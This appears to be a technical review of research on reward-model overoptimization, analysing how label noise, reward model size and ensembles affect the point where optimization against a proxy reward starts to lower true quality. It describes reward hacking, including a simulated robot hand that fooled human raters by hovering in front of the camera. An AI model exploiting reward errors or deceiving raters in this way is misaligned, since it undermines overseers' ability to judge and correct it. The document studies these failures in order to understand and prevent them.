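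The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods while the proxy reward kept rising. Averages over many prompts show this clearly, but results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it selected a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). From 30,000 samples it selected a sentence about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold model was also an imperfect stand-in for the truth.

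### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a simple formula fits the average gold reward:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in PPO.) The term αd describes the initial improvement, and βd² describes the harm that eventually exceeds it.

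The slope of R, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), so the gold reward peaks at a KL distance of α²/(4β²) nats, with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d of the peak and so four times its KL distance. For example, a curve that peaks at 4 nats returns to its starting level at 16. Best-of-n takes about 150 samples to reach 4 nats and about 24 million to reach 16.

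The team chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula still fitted well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. They did not have the same success predicting the proxy reward.

For PPO, the best-fitting formula was R = d(α − β log d), which peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The formula can't be right near the starting model because its slope there is infinite.

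Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the height of the best-of-n peak and quadruples its KL distance from the starting model. The language model's size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

### Fewer labels, without flips

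Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, although the trends in α and β were less clean than those for proxy size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the test loss only to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so new comparisons helped more than repeated training on the old ones. Larger reward models did not begin to improve on guessing with substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones. The team warned that this result might be peculiar to their setup, since it conflicted with other results inside OpenAI.

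In this experiment, removing clean labels made overoptimization worse even though no labels were flipped. Part of AlpacaFarm's decline could likewise have come from the information lost by flipping labels.

### Adding random flips

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in 2023 with public models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold standard was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm had trained on human labels. They collected responses to 46,000 prompts and trained some reward models on error-free labels and others on labels with 25% flipped. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Going further would have taken a lot of compute, since generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts already took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

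With error-free labels, the decline under best-of-n was hard to see within this range, but it did occur. The team trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. Some led to a decline and at least one did not.

The model that avoided the decline had the highest loss on test pairs. This appears to conflict with a hypothesis in the 2022 paper, for which Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported weak evidence, that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimization. The five models' losses differed only slightly, so the two findings may be compatible. But a developer choosing among these similar models could not have used test loss to find the one that avoided the decline.

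Single reward models clearly overoptimized with 25% of the labels flipped, so Coste and colleagues used the flipped labels to study the effects of model and data size. They noted that AlpacaFarm's ablation had given a similar result. They also flipped 25% to imitate disagreement between people, but that rate overstates how often each person errs.

The label flips also made single models harder to control under PPO. It took a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, and this reduced performance considerably. The overoptimized answers were long and repetitive. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one model named the right airport and then repeatedly called it a major hub and a popular destination.

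In a further test, the team flipped 35% of the labels, and single models again overoptimized more than the ensembles described below. The team did not fit the best-of-n formula to the curves at the three flip rates. Those fits would have shown how far the flips moved the peak and how much they lowered it.

### Averaging fails where caution works

Coste and colleagues were mainly testing a remedy, which was to combine the five reward models into an ensemble. They tried using the average reward, the lowest reward, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between the rewards.

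Suppose all five models give response A a reward of 2. Four of them give response B a reward of 1, but the fifth has a flaw and gives it 8.

| | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

When the five models' scores are averaged, one flawed model is enough to make B win. An optimizer searches for responses like B, and the more the models differ, the more such responses it can find. Flipping 25% of the labels made the variance between the models much higher at the start of PPO training. The variance then grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimized the average, but only by about 20% when it optimized a reward with a small variance penalty.

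Under best-of-n, the two cautious combinations avoided the decline with and without flipped labels, while the average overoptimized when 25% of the labels were flipped. Under PPO, the cautious combinations alone reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what single models needed, removed it with no visible loss of performance.

All five models were trained on the same flipped labels. If the flips had caused the same errors in all five, every model would have overrated the same responses, and neither the lowest reward nor the variance would have revealed the problem. The cautious combinations succeeded, which suggests that much of the harmful error differed between training runs. An ensemble would protect less against a bias that annotators share, since every model would learn it.

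The size of the ensembles' improvement over single models depends on the measure. At the end of best-of-n, their average gold reward was higher by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones, which makes label noise look very harmful. When responses were compared prompt by prompt, however, the variance-penalized ensemble's response had the higher gold reward 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped ones, which is hardly a difference. The same gain in average reward is a larger percentage when the baseline average is low, and a minority of very bad responses can pull that average down.

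By the same count, plain averaging did nearly as well as using the lowest reward under best-of-n with flipped labels, at 57.8% against 58.3%. Averaging did worse under PPO. With the smallest reward models, its win rate against single models was 50.8%, no better than chance, while the variance penalty's was 59.0%.

### Why one simulation needed flips

The three simulations differ in several ways that could decide whether a decline shows up without noise.

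| | Gao, Schulman and Hilton | AlpacaFarm | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of reward model | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion |
| Gold standard | Reward model, 6 billion | Prompted GPT-4 | Reward model, 7 billion |
| Training labels | Up to 90,000 | 10,000 | 46,000 |
| Largest n | 60,000 | 1,024 | 12,500 |
| KL distance at that n | 10.0 nats | 5.9 nats | 8.4 nats |
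| Decline without flips | Clear | None seen | In some reward models, hard to see |

The size of the reward model probably matters. Larger proxies peaked later in the 2022 experiment, and AlpacaFarm's proxies were larger than any in the other two experiments. AlpacaFarm used 10,000 labels, which is well above the threshold of 2,000 but far fewer than the others used, and this should have made its proxies peak earlier.

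The range of optimization may matter even more. The best-of-n formula gives a rough estimate of how far the gold reward could have declined in each experiment. If the gold reward peaks at a distance d*, the share of the peak gain lost by distance d is (d/d* − 1)². The next table gives this share at each experiment's largest n. A loss above 100% means the responses are worse than the starting model's.

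| Gold reward peaks at | Lost by n = 1,024 | Lost by n = 12,500 | Lost by n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats (n of about 19) | 52% | 111% | 153% |
| 4 nats (n of about 150) | 5% | 20% | 34% |
| 6 nats (n of about 1,100) | Peak not reached | 3% | 8% |

If the curve for GPT-4's clean labels had peaked at 4 nats, AlpacaFarm would have measured a loss of only 5% of the gain. On a gain of 10 percentage points in win rate, that is half a point, well inside the standard error of about 1.75. If label flips moved the peak to 2 nats, half the gain would disappear within the same range, and the decline would be easy to detect. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula describes gold rewards and AlpacaFarm measured win rates. Still, they show that overoptimization can seem to require label noise simply because the experiment stops too early to detect it with clean labels.

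Chance could also have affected the result. Each curve in AlpacaFarm's sweep of flip rates came from a single reward model, and Coste and colleagues found that some reward models led to a decline while others trained on the same clean data did not. So a single curve that keeps rising is weak evidence that clean labels prevent overoptimization.

AlpacaFarm's PPO runs also kept improving with the single GPT-4 prompt. The range of optimization explains this result less well, because PPO can move a model much further than best-of-n. AlpacaFarm's runs did use a small KL penalty, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton used none in their main PPO experiments. The large reward model may be a better explanation.

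The two experiments with gold reward models fit the view that label noise hastens a decline that would happen without it. AlpacaFarm's finding that the decline grew with the flip rate also fits this view. All of this evidence comes from randomly flipped labels, which only partly resemble human errors.

### The cost of rising noise

In 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how much performance falls as the noise rate rises. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), multiplied by a penalty coefficient, as the reward of a response. It puts the difference between the two responses' rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to fit the formula to the labels. As in PPO, a larger coefficient keeps the model closer to where it started.

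The task was to write summaries of Reddit posts or helpful replies in a dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter model. The team then corrupted the labels in one of three ways: flipping a fixed share at random, drawing each label from a Bradley-Terry model so that close pairs were wrong more often than clear ones, or adding a random number to each gold score before comparing the scores. They tuned each method to give noise rates from 5% to 50%.

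Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but training on entirely random labels made it worse.

At equal noise rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm. One objection to AlpacaFarm's flips is that they hit clear pairs as often as close ones, while people mostly disagree on close pairs. In this experiment, that difference did not significantly change the final win rate, but it did affect whether cleaning the data helped. Dropping close pairs improved the results when errors were concentrated there, even when it removed more than half the data, but it did not help with random flips. The team used the gold model itself to find the close pairs,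 which a developer would not have.

A low final win rate doesn't show whether a model learned too little from poor labels or passed a peak and learned too much from their errors. In the 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping PPO early. If the models trained on noisy labels in the 2024 experiment had passed a peak, a stronger penalty should therefore have recovered some of the loss. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger penalty generally did not help and sometimes hurt, which suggests that their models had mostly learned too little.

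### Unreliable judges in place of random flips

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty in a more recent experiment, reported in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025). They had small language models supervise larger ones. The small model wrote the example answers for fine-tuning, and a version of it then chose between the larger model's responses for DPO. Two of the four settings used grade-school mathematics, where the researchers could check answers against the correct ones. The other two used writing database queries and following instructions safely.

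DPO brought little or no improvement over fine-tuning on the examples in any of the four settings. It did improve the model when the researchers replaced the small judge with an oracle that always picked the better answer. They then varied the penalty in one of the mathematics settings, where a two-billion-parameter model supervised one with seven billion. Weaker penalties consistently gave better results with the oracle's choices, but with the small judge's choices, only a narrow range of stronger penalties brought any gain. Results with an even mix of the two kinds of label fell in between.

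This is what one would expect if unreliable labels made the peak come earlier. A developer would then need a strong penalty to stop before the decline, and that penalty would keep the model from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that overoptimization caused DPO's failure. Their remedy uses the comparisons to choose which example answers to replace with model-written ones, then fine-tunes the model again from scratch. It did better than DPO in all four settings.

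However, the small judges' errors were systematic. A weak model tends to fail on the same kinds of problem, and a second copy would probably make many of the same mistakes. This is closer to shared bias than to label noise as AlpacaFarm simulated it. The experiment had no condition with random errors at the same rate, so it can't show whether a strong penalty was necessary because the errors were frequent or because they were systematic. The difference between systematic and random errors may also be why the penalty helped here and not in the 2024 experiment, although the tasks, models and number of training rounds also differed.

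The researchers also tried human judges under time pressure, giving them 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. DPO improved slowly with a strong penalty. With a weak penalty it improved quickly and then levelled off, but it had not declined after two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. This pattern looked more like the simulation with reliable comparisons, perhaps because people could judge answers to these everyday instructions well enough even in a hurry.

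### Noise tests from 2026

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2's graded preferences, which use a seven-step scale from significantly worse to significantly better. When they replaced 25% of the labels with random ones, accuracy on benchmarks of ordinary comparisons matched that of a model trained on the original labels. When they replaced 50%, the models still learned something useful.

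The noise was much milder than in AlpacaFarm, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A random grade on a seven-step scale falls on the opposite side of the middle three times out of seven, so replacing 25% of the labels with random grades reverses about 11% of all preferences. AlpacaFarm still showed no decline at a flip rate of 17.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also didn't optimize a language model against these reward models, and benchmark accuracy may be as poor a predictor of what optimization would do as agreement on ordinary pairs was in AlpacaFarm.

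The second experiment did optimize language models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flipped labels in a safety dataset and trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with a method that drops suspicious labels. It then trained language models against each using GRPO, a relative of PPO. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, dropping suspicious labels raised the scores on three safety tests from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

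The paper attributes the lower scores to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the standard reward model. The safety results can't confirm this, because they show only the end of training and include no reward model trained on the original labels. A reward model that had simply learned less from the flipped labels could have produced the same scores. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring a gold reward at several points during training, for both clean and flipped labels, as Coste and colleagues did in 2023.

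## How random label errors make a reward model exploitable

The simulations suggest that random flips make gold reward decline earlier, even though they favour neither response. One possible reason is that flips make every label less informative. Another is that they leave some uncommon features of responses with mostly wrong labels, and optimization then finds responses with those features.

### A weaker signal in every label

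Suppose annotators choose response A over response B with probability p, and an experimenter then flips each label with probability ε. A label for A can come from an unflipped choice of A or a flipped choice of B, so its probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If 25% of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference becomes 70% and a 60% preference becomes 55%. Every share moves halfway towards 50%, but the majority still favors the same response. With enough labels on each pair, a reward model could still learn which response people prefer.

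Random flips sharply increase the number of labels a reward model needs, however. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 100 labels. If 25% of labels are flipped, that preference appears as 55%, half as far from 50%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, so the same margin now requires 400. In general, when a fraction ε of labels is flipped, each label on a close pair keeps (1 − 2ε)² of its information. At 25% flips that is a quarter, so 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,500 without flips. The loss is larger on clear pairs: when annotators choose A 90% of the time, the same flip rate leaves a label with only about 11% of its information about the size of the reward gap.

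The same factor appears in proofs about preference training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. With n labels and d adjustable parameters, its upper bound on the model's error is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), so keeping that bound fixed requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often a model trained with some labels flipped ranks new pairs correctly. They model prompts as points on a sphere that form two clusters with opposite correct answers. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model makes almost no mistakes on new pairs until the flip rate ε gets close to 50%. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures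 how tight the clusters are.

Im and Li then trained Llama models on two sets of statements expressing or rejecting a kind of behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that cannot communicate. In the eight-billion-parameter model's internal representation, the two sides of the trade question were more than three times as far apart as those of the safety question. Accuracy on the safety question began its roughly linear fall towards chance at a lower flip rate than accuracy on the trade question.

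These results explain how a model can stay accurate on ordinary comparisons despite many wrong labels. They provide little evidence about overoptimization, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and nobody searched for responses that the model would score incorrectly.

### Is noise only a shortage of labels?

If label flips only removed information, AlpacaFarm's noisy datasets would behave like smaller clean ones. The decline in AlpacaFarm first appeared at a flip rate of 25%, where 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. That is close to 2,000 comparisons, the point below which Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models did barely better than guessing. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two experiments used very different models.

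Flipped labels also distort the rewards, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. In a hypothetical dataset, the two responses in each pair differ in only one feature. Annotators choose correct answers over incorrect ones 99% of the time, and polite answers over rude ones and tidy answers over messy ones each 90% of the time.

| | Reward without flips | Reward with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
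| Correct | 4.6 | 1.07 |
| Polite | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Tidy | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Polite and tidy together | 4.4 | 1.69 |

When no labels are flipped, the reward model scores a correct answer that is rude and messy slightly above an incorrect one that is polite and tidy. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random puts the incorrect answer well ahead. The flips shrink the largest reward gap the most, because neither answer in a pair can then be preferred more than 75% of the time. Politeness and tidiness therefore gain weight relative to correctness, and an optimizer could exploit this by making wrong answers more polite and tidy. Real training pairs differ in several features at once, which would correct some of the distortion.

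Chowdhury and colleagues remove this bias by changing the loss. They multiply the loss for the observed label by 1 − ε, where ε is the flip rate, subtract ε times the loss for the opposite label, and divide the result by 1 − 2ε. On average this equals the loss on unflipped labels. Developers have to know or estimate ε, and the correction doesn't restore the lost information. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the corrected method held up better than standard DPO when the researchers added noise.

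### Features learned backwards

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of a particular fault. Suppose a bad feature, such as an invented quotation, occurs in only five training pairs, and annotators reject it every time. If random flips reverse three or more of the five labels, the dataset favours the feature. The next table gives the chance of this and the expected number of bad features the reward model would learn to reward if the dataset contains 200 such features. The figure of 200 is hypothetical, and the others follow from the flip rate.

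| Flip rate | What 10,000 labels on close pairs are worth | Chance that most of the five labels are wrong | Features learned backwards, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | About 4,200 | 4% | 8 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 10% | 21 |
| 35% | 900 | 24% | 47 |

When 25% of labels are flipped at random, a feature that occurs in 50 pairs has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of having most of its labels wrong. Random errors average out for common features but not for rare ones, and every large collection of text has many rare features.

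A smaller dataset without flips would fail differently. If a developer kept a random 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs, they would have about a 24% chance of losing all five examples of a given feature. The dataset would then contain no evidence about that feature, rather than misleading evidence. In practice the difference may be less clear, because a neural network still scores unfamiliar features based on whatever they resemble.

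*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes an even simpler case without any flips. The first of three possible responses has a true reward one unit higher than the other two. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling however high its learned reward rises, so full training makes it the highest-scoring response and optimization then selects it every time.

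Ordinary training stops well before rewards become infinite, and Zhu and colleagues show why this helps. After one training step from equal rewards, a response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so a single lucky win raises it only slightly. Their method keeps this protection during longer training by gradually replacing each label with the model's own prediction. Labels on frequent comparisons barely change, while those on rare comparisons move towards an even split.

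In Zhu and colleagues' main test, a six-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. PPO overoptimized standard reward models within a few thousand steps, but with smoothed reward models the gold reward kept rising. This supports the idea that fitting individual noisy labels too closely leads to overoptimization. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the variance of preference data, though they accept that bias may also contribute.

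In the rare-feature example, most of the backward features would have a vote of three to two, which adds only log(3/2), or about 0.4 units of reward. One such feature would rarely outweigh a serious fault, so an optimizer would have to combine several or use one that had won all its comparisons.

The ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested also suggest that flipped labels did more harm by weakening the training signal than by teaching reward models some features backwards. Models trained on the same flipped labels should have learned many of the same features backwards, but much of the harmful error seemed to differ between them. That error probably came from the weaker signal, which makes many scores depend on random differences between training runs.

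### Errors that only a search finds

Research on image classifiers also suggests that label noise can make a model vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs, as well as less accurate. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) studies classifiers that fit every training label, including the flipped ones. Each mislabelled example can create a small region around itself where the classifier is wrong. Ordinary test inputs seldom fall into these regions, so accuracy may stay high, but someone who tries many small changes to an input can find one.

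Paleka and Sanyal prove that with enough training examples, random noise leaves at least a quarter of all inputs close to such an error. For images of handwritten digits, a rough calculation puts the number of examples needed at 10^784, but earlier experiments had found the effect with 50,000. They conclude that the practical effect must also depend on the data and on how the classifier learns.

An optimizer resembles that search, since it tries many responses and keeps those that score highest. The comparison is loose because developers often train reward models for a single pass through the data, so the models have less opportunity to memorize wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal also found that classifiers were less vulnerable when trained on human labelers' mistakes than on uniform noise at the same rate. If that holds for preference labels, AlpacaFarm's random flips do more harm than human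 errors would at the same rate.

### Why noisy scores are not enough

It is tempting to explain overoptimization by saying that the reward model's scores are noisy and that an optimizer picks responses with lucky errors. This does happen, but it doesn't usually make the responses worse. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus noise that has nothing to do with the response's quality, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that the average gold reward of responses with a proxy reward of s is then

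average gold reward + (s − average proxy reward) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. They call this regressional Goodhart. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average.

For example, if the gold reward and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. Best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by about 2.5 and the gold reward by 1.25, while best-of-1,024 raises them by about 4.6 and 2.3. The noise inflates the proxy reward and wastes some of the optimization, but the gold reward never declines. Noise could even delay a decline that has another cause, because selecting for favorable noise weakens selection for the feature that causes the decline.

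Gao, Schulman and Hilton did see a downturn, so something else must have caused it. They expect most of it came from reward models failing on responses unlike their training data, which they call extremal Goodhart. In their best-of-n formula, they associate regressional Goodhart with a lower α, the initial slope, and extremal Goodhart with β, the term that eventually pulls the curve down. If a decline appears only with flipped labels, the flips must do more than add independent noise to the scores.

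A small group of bad responses with very high scores would be enough. Suppose one response in 500 from the starting model is bad but scores higher than any ordinary response. The eight backward features at a flip rate of 17.5% could produce such a group. Each feature occurs in five pairs in 10,000, or about one response in 4,000, so together the eight occur in about one response in 500. In the next table, also an invented example, the reward model ranks all ordinary responses correctly. Ordinary responses have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the bad ones have a quality of −3.

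| n | Chance of meeting a bad response | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3% | 1.6 |
| 32 | 6% | 1.8 |
| 128 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87% | −2.2 |

Quality peaks at around n = 32 and falls far below its starting level by n = 1,024, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Someone testing the reward model on random pairs would hardly notice the problem, because only about one pair in 250 would contain a bad response. If the 21 features learned backwards at 25% flips all scored as highly, best-of-128 sampling would draw at least one bad response 49% of the time instead of 23%. The example assumes that the bad features have very high scores, which would not result from a three-to-two vote.

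### Heavy tails and uneven errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when errors in the proxy reward can cancel the benefit of optimization. This depends partly on how common very large errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it shrinks at least exponentially.

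With heavy-tailed errors, a model can gain a large proxy reward while changing very little. Suppose errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion, and training raises that probability to 1%. The average proxy reward then rises by at least 10, at a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. If the error is independent of quality, the responses are no better than before. If the probability of an error above t were instead e^−t, errors above 1,000 would start out far rarer, and raising their probability to 1% would require about 10 nats.

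Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model can reach any proxy reward with no more real quality than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and a KL penalty can't rule it out. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, response quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

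They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. A search for high-scoring strings also found none that would be useful to an optimizer. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the chat model's average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them.

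If the errors are light-tailed, the observed declines need another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent. One of their examples shows that a little dependence is enough. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have random errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but extremely high scores nearly always belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors, because a response without errors would have to be extraordinarily good to score as high. As the required score rises, the average quality of the responses that reach it falls back toward zero.

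Random label flips could cause this kind of problem. They don't favour either response in any pair, but they produce larger scoring errors for rare kinds of response, which have few labels to average over. Optimization would then favour those kinds because their scores vary more. If these rare responses also tend to be bad, quality can fall below the starting level, as in the example with one bad response in 500.

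### How much gain noisy labels allow

How far optimization can usefully go therefore depends on how many labels there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the gold reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K nats, the largest gain grows roughly as

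√min(log M, K).

The first limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. The best of 2M random draws improves only slowly as M grows. The second limit arises because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. Optimizing beyond a distance of about log M brings little further benefit and risks overoptimization.

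The upper limit is the same whether labels are error-free or drawn from a Bradley-Terry model. Noise lowers the method's guaranteed gain by a constant factor, and this loss disappears as the number of comparisons grows. If flips only reduced 10,000 labels to the equivalent of 2,500, the useful KL distance would therefore shrink by roughly log 4, or 1.4 nats. By the best-of-n formula from the previous section, moving a peak from 4 nats to 2.6 would raise the gain lost by n = 1,024 from 5% to about 26%. A shortage of information alone could make an existing decline much easier to see.

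The theory also shows that noisy labels don't have to cause overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues' guarantee uses an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward given all the labels. With this proxy, any optimized model's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so one cannot rise while the other falls. A response with little evidence behind it gets a score close to the average, even if it won its only comparison by chance. Standard reward models don't pull poorly supported scores toward the average in this way, which may be why Zhu and colleagues' smoothing and Coste and colleagues' ensembles help.

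To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. Without noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks.

They repeated the test for the two smaller proxies with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the error-free labels. The formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. It is much more certain that the gain grows slowly, because formulas in which it rises with M or its square root fitted far worse.

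This was a lot of noise by human standards. If 33.6% of one annotator's labels are wrong, and a second annotator has the same chance of error on each pair but errs independently, they agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, which is at or below the low end of the range for human datasets. However, Bradley-Terry noise falls mainly on close pairs, unlike AlpacaFarm's flips. The fits also describe only the height of the peak, so they don't show whether noise makes the gold reward fall faster after the peak.

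Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Besides using best-of-n, they approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting responses the starting model had already written. PPO can produce responses that would almost never appear in such a sample. Human labels could also contain a bias that annotators share, which neither noise model covers. More labels would then make the reward model more confident in that bias.

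## Whether noisy raters are exploitable raters

Someone who has read AlpacaFarm could easily reason as follows:

1. People who compare responses often disagree.
2. Simulated raters reproduced the overoptimization seen with human labels only when their labels were noisy.
3. So optimization exploits the noise in raters' judgements.
4. So noisy raters are exploitable, and a model trained on their judgements will learn to fool them.

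The first premise is true, although some disagreement comes from stable differences in taste. The second is true of AlpacaFarm's experiments, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimization even with error-free labels. Even if both premises were always true, the conclusion would not follow, because the argument uses "exploit" in two senses. The optimizer in AlpacaFarm exploited a reward model, whereas the conclusion is about exploiting people.

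### Exploiting a reward model and exploiting a person

An optimizer exploits a reward model when it finds responses that score highly but that raters would reject. It exploits the raters when it finds responses that they approve of but would reject with the time and knowledge to check them. Distinguishing the two requires the reward model's score, the raters' approval, and a check that doesn't rely on their approval, such as a known correct answer.

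| | Reward model's score | Raters' approval | Checked correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Exploited reward model | Rises | Falls | Usually falls |
| Exploited raters | Rises | Rises | Flat or falling |

Raters can be exploited even when they agree. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to grasp it. The raters all saw the same view, so they could have all agreed and been wrong.

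A consistent rater can still be easy to sway. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen language models choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. In another condition, Wu correctly named each model's choice but pressed it to switch. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91% of the time. Sticking to a choice and resisting pressure were clearly separate abilities in these models, though people may behave differently.

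### The judges who saw the decline

Crowdworkers labelled the comparisons in AlpacaFarm's human experiment and judged the resulting models. The win rate from their judgments rose and then fell. Past the peak, they were rejecting responses that the reward model scored highly, which is the case in the second row of the table. If PPO had trained the model to fool them, their approval would have kept rising.

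The same people could give labels too poor to train a robust reward model and still recognize its failures, because training demands more of the labels than evaluation does. The reward model had to predict from 10,000 single votes how people would judge any response, including kinds that hardly appeared in the data. The judges saw the optimized responses themselves, and their votes on 805 instructions were needed only to estimate one average.

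In one AlpacaFarm result, simulated raters judged the model better after PPO on the noisy pool's labels, but crowdworkers did not. This looks more like rater exploitation, though it is not clear evidence of it, because the simulated raters may have had different preferences from the crowdworkers.

### Unbiased noise and the ranking of models

Dubois and colleagues evaluated models with simulated judges that had no random flips, because uniform noise does not change how models rank. It moves every expected win rate the same fraction of the way towards 50%, as flips did to the vote shares in the previous section. With 25% flips, a win rate of 55% becomes 52.5% and one of 44% becomes 47%. The gap between the two models halves, but their order stays the same at any flip rate below 50%. A model optimized for approval with this kind of noise therefore gains nothing by departing from what careful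 judges would approve.

This holds only if the noise affects every model equally. Suppose careful judges would prefer one model's answers 30% of the time and another's 20%, but the second model writes so confusingly that judges get 40% of its comparisons wrong. If they make no errors on the first model, it wins 30% of its comparisons, while the second wins 44%. Writing answers that are hard to judge can therefore raise a model's win rate even when judges are equally likely to flip its wins and its losses.

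Random errors can move a win rate towards 50% but not past it. If raters choose the worse answer more than half the time, their errors must be biased in one direction.

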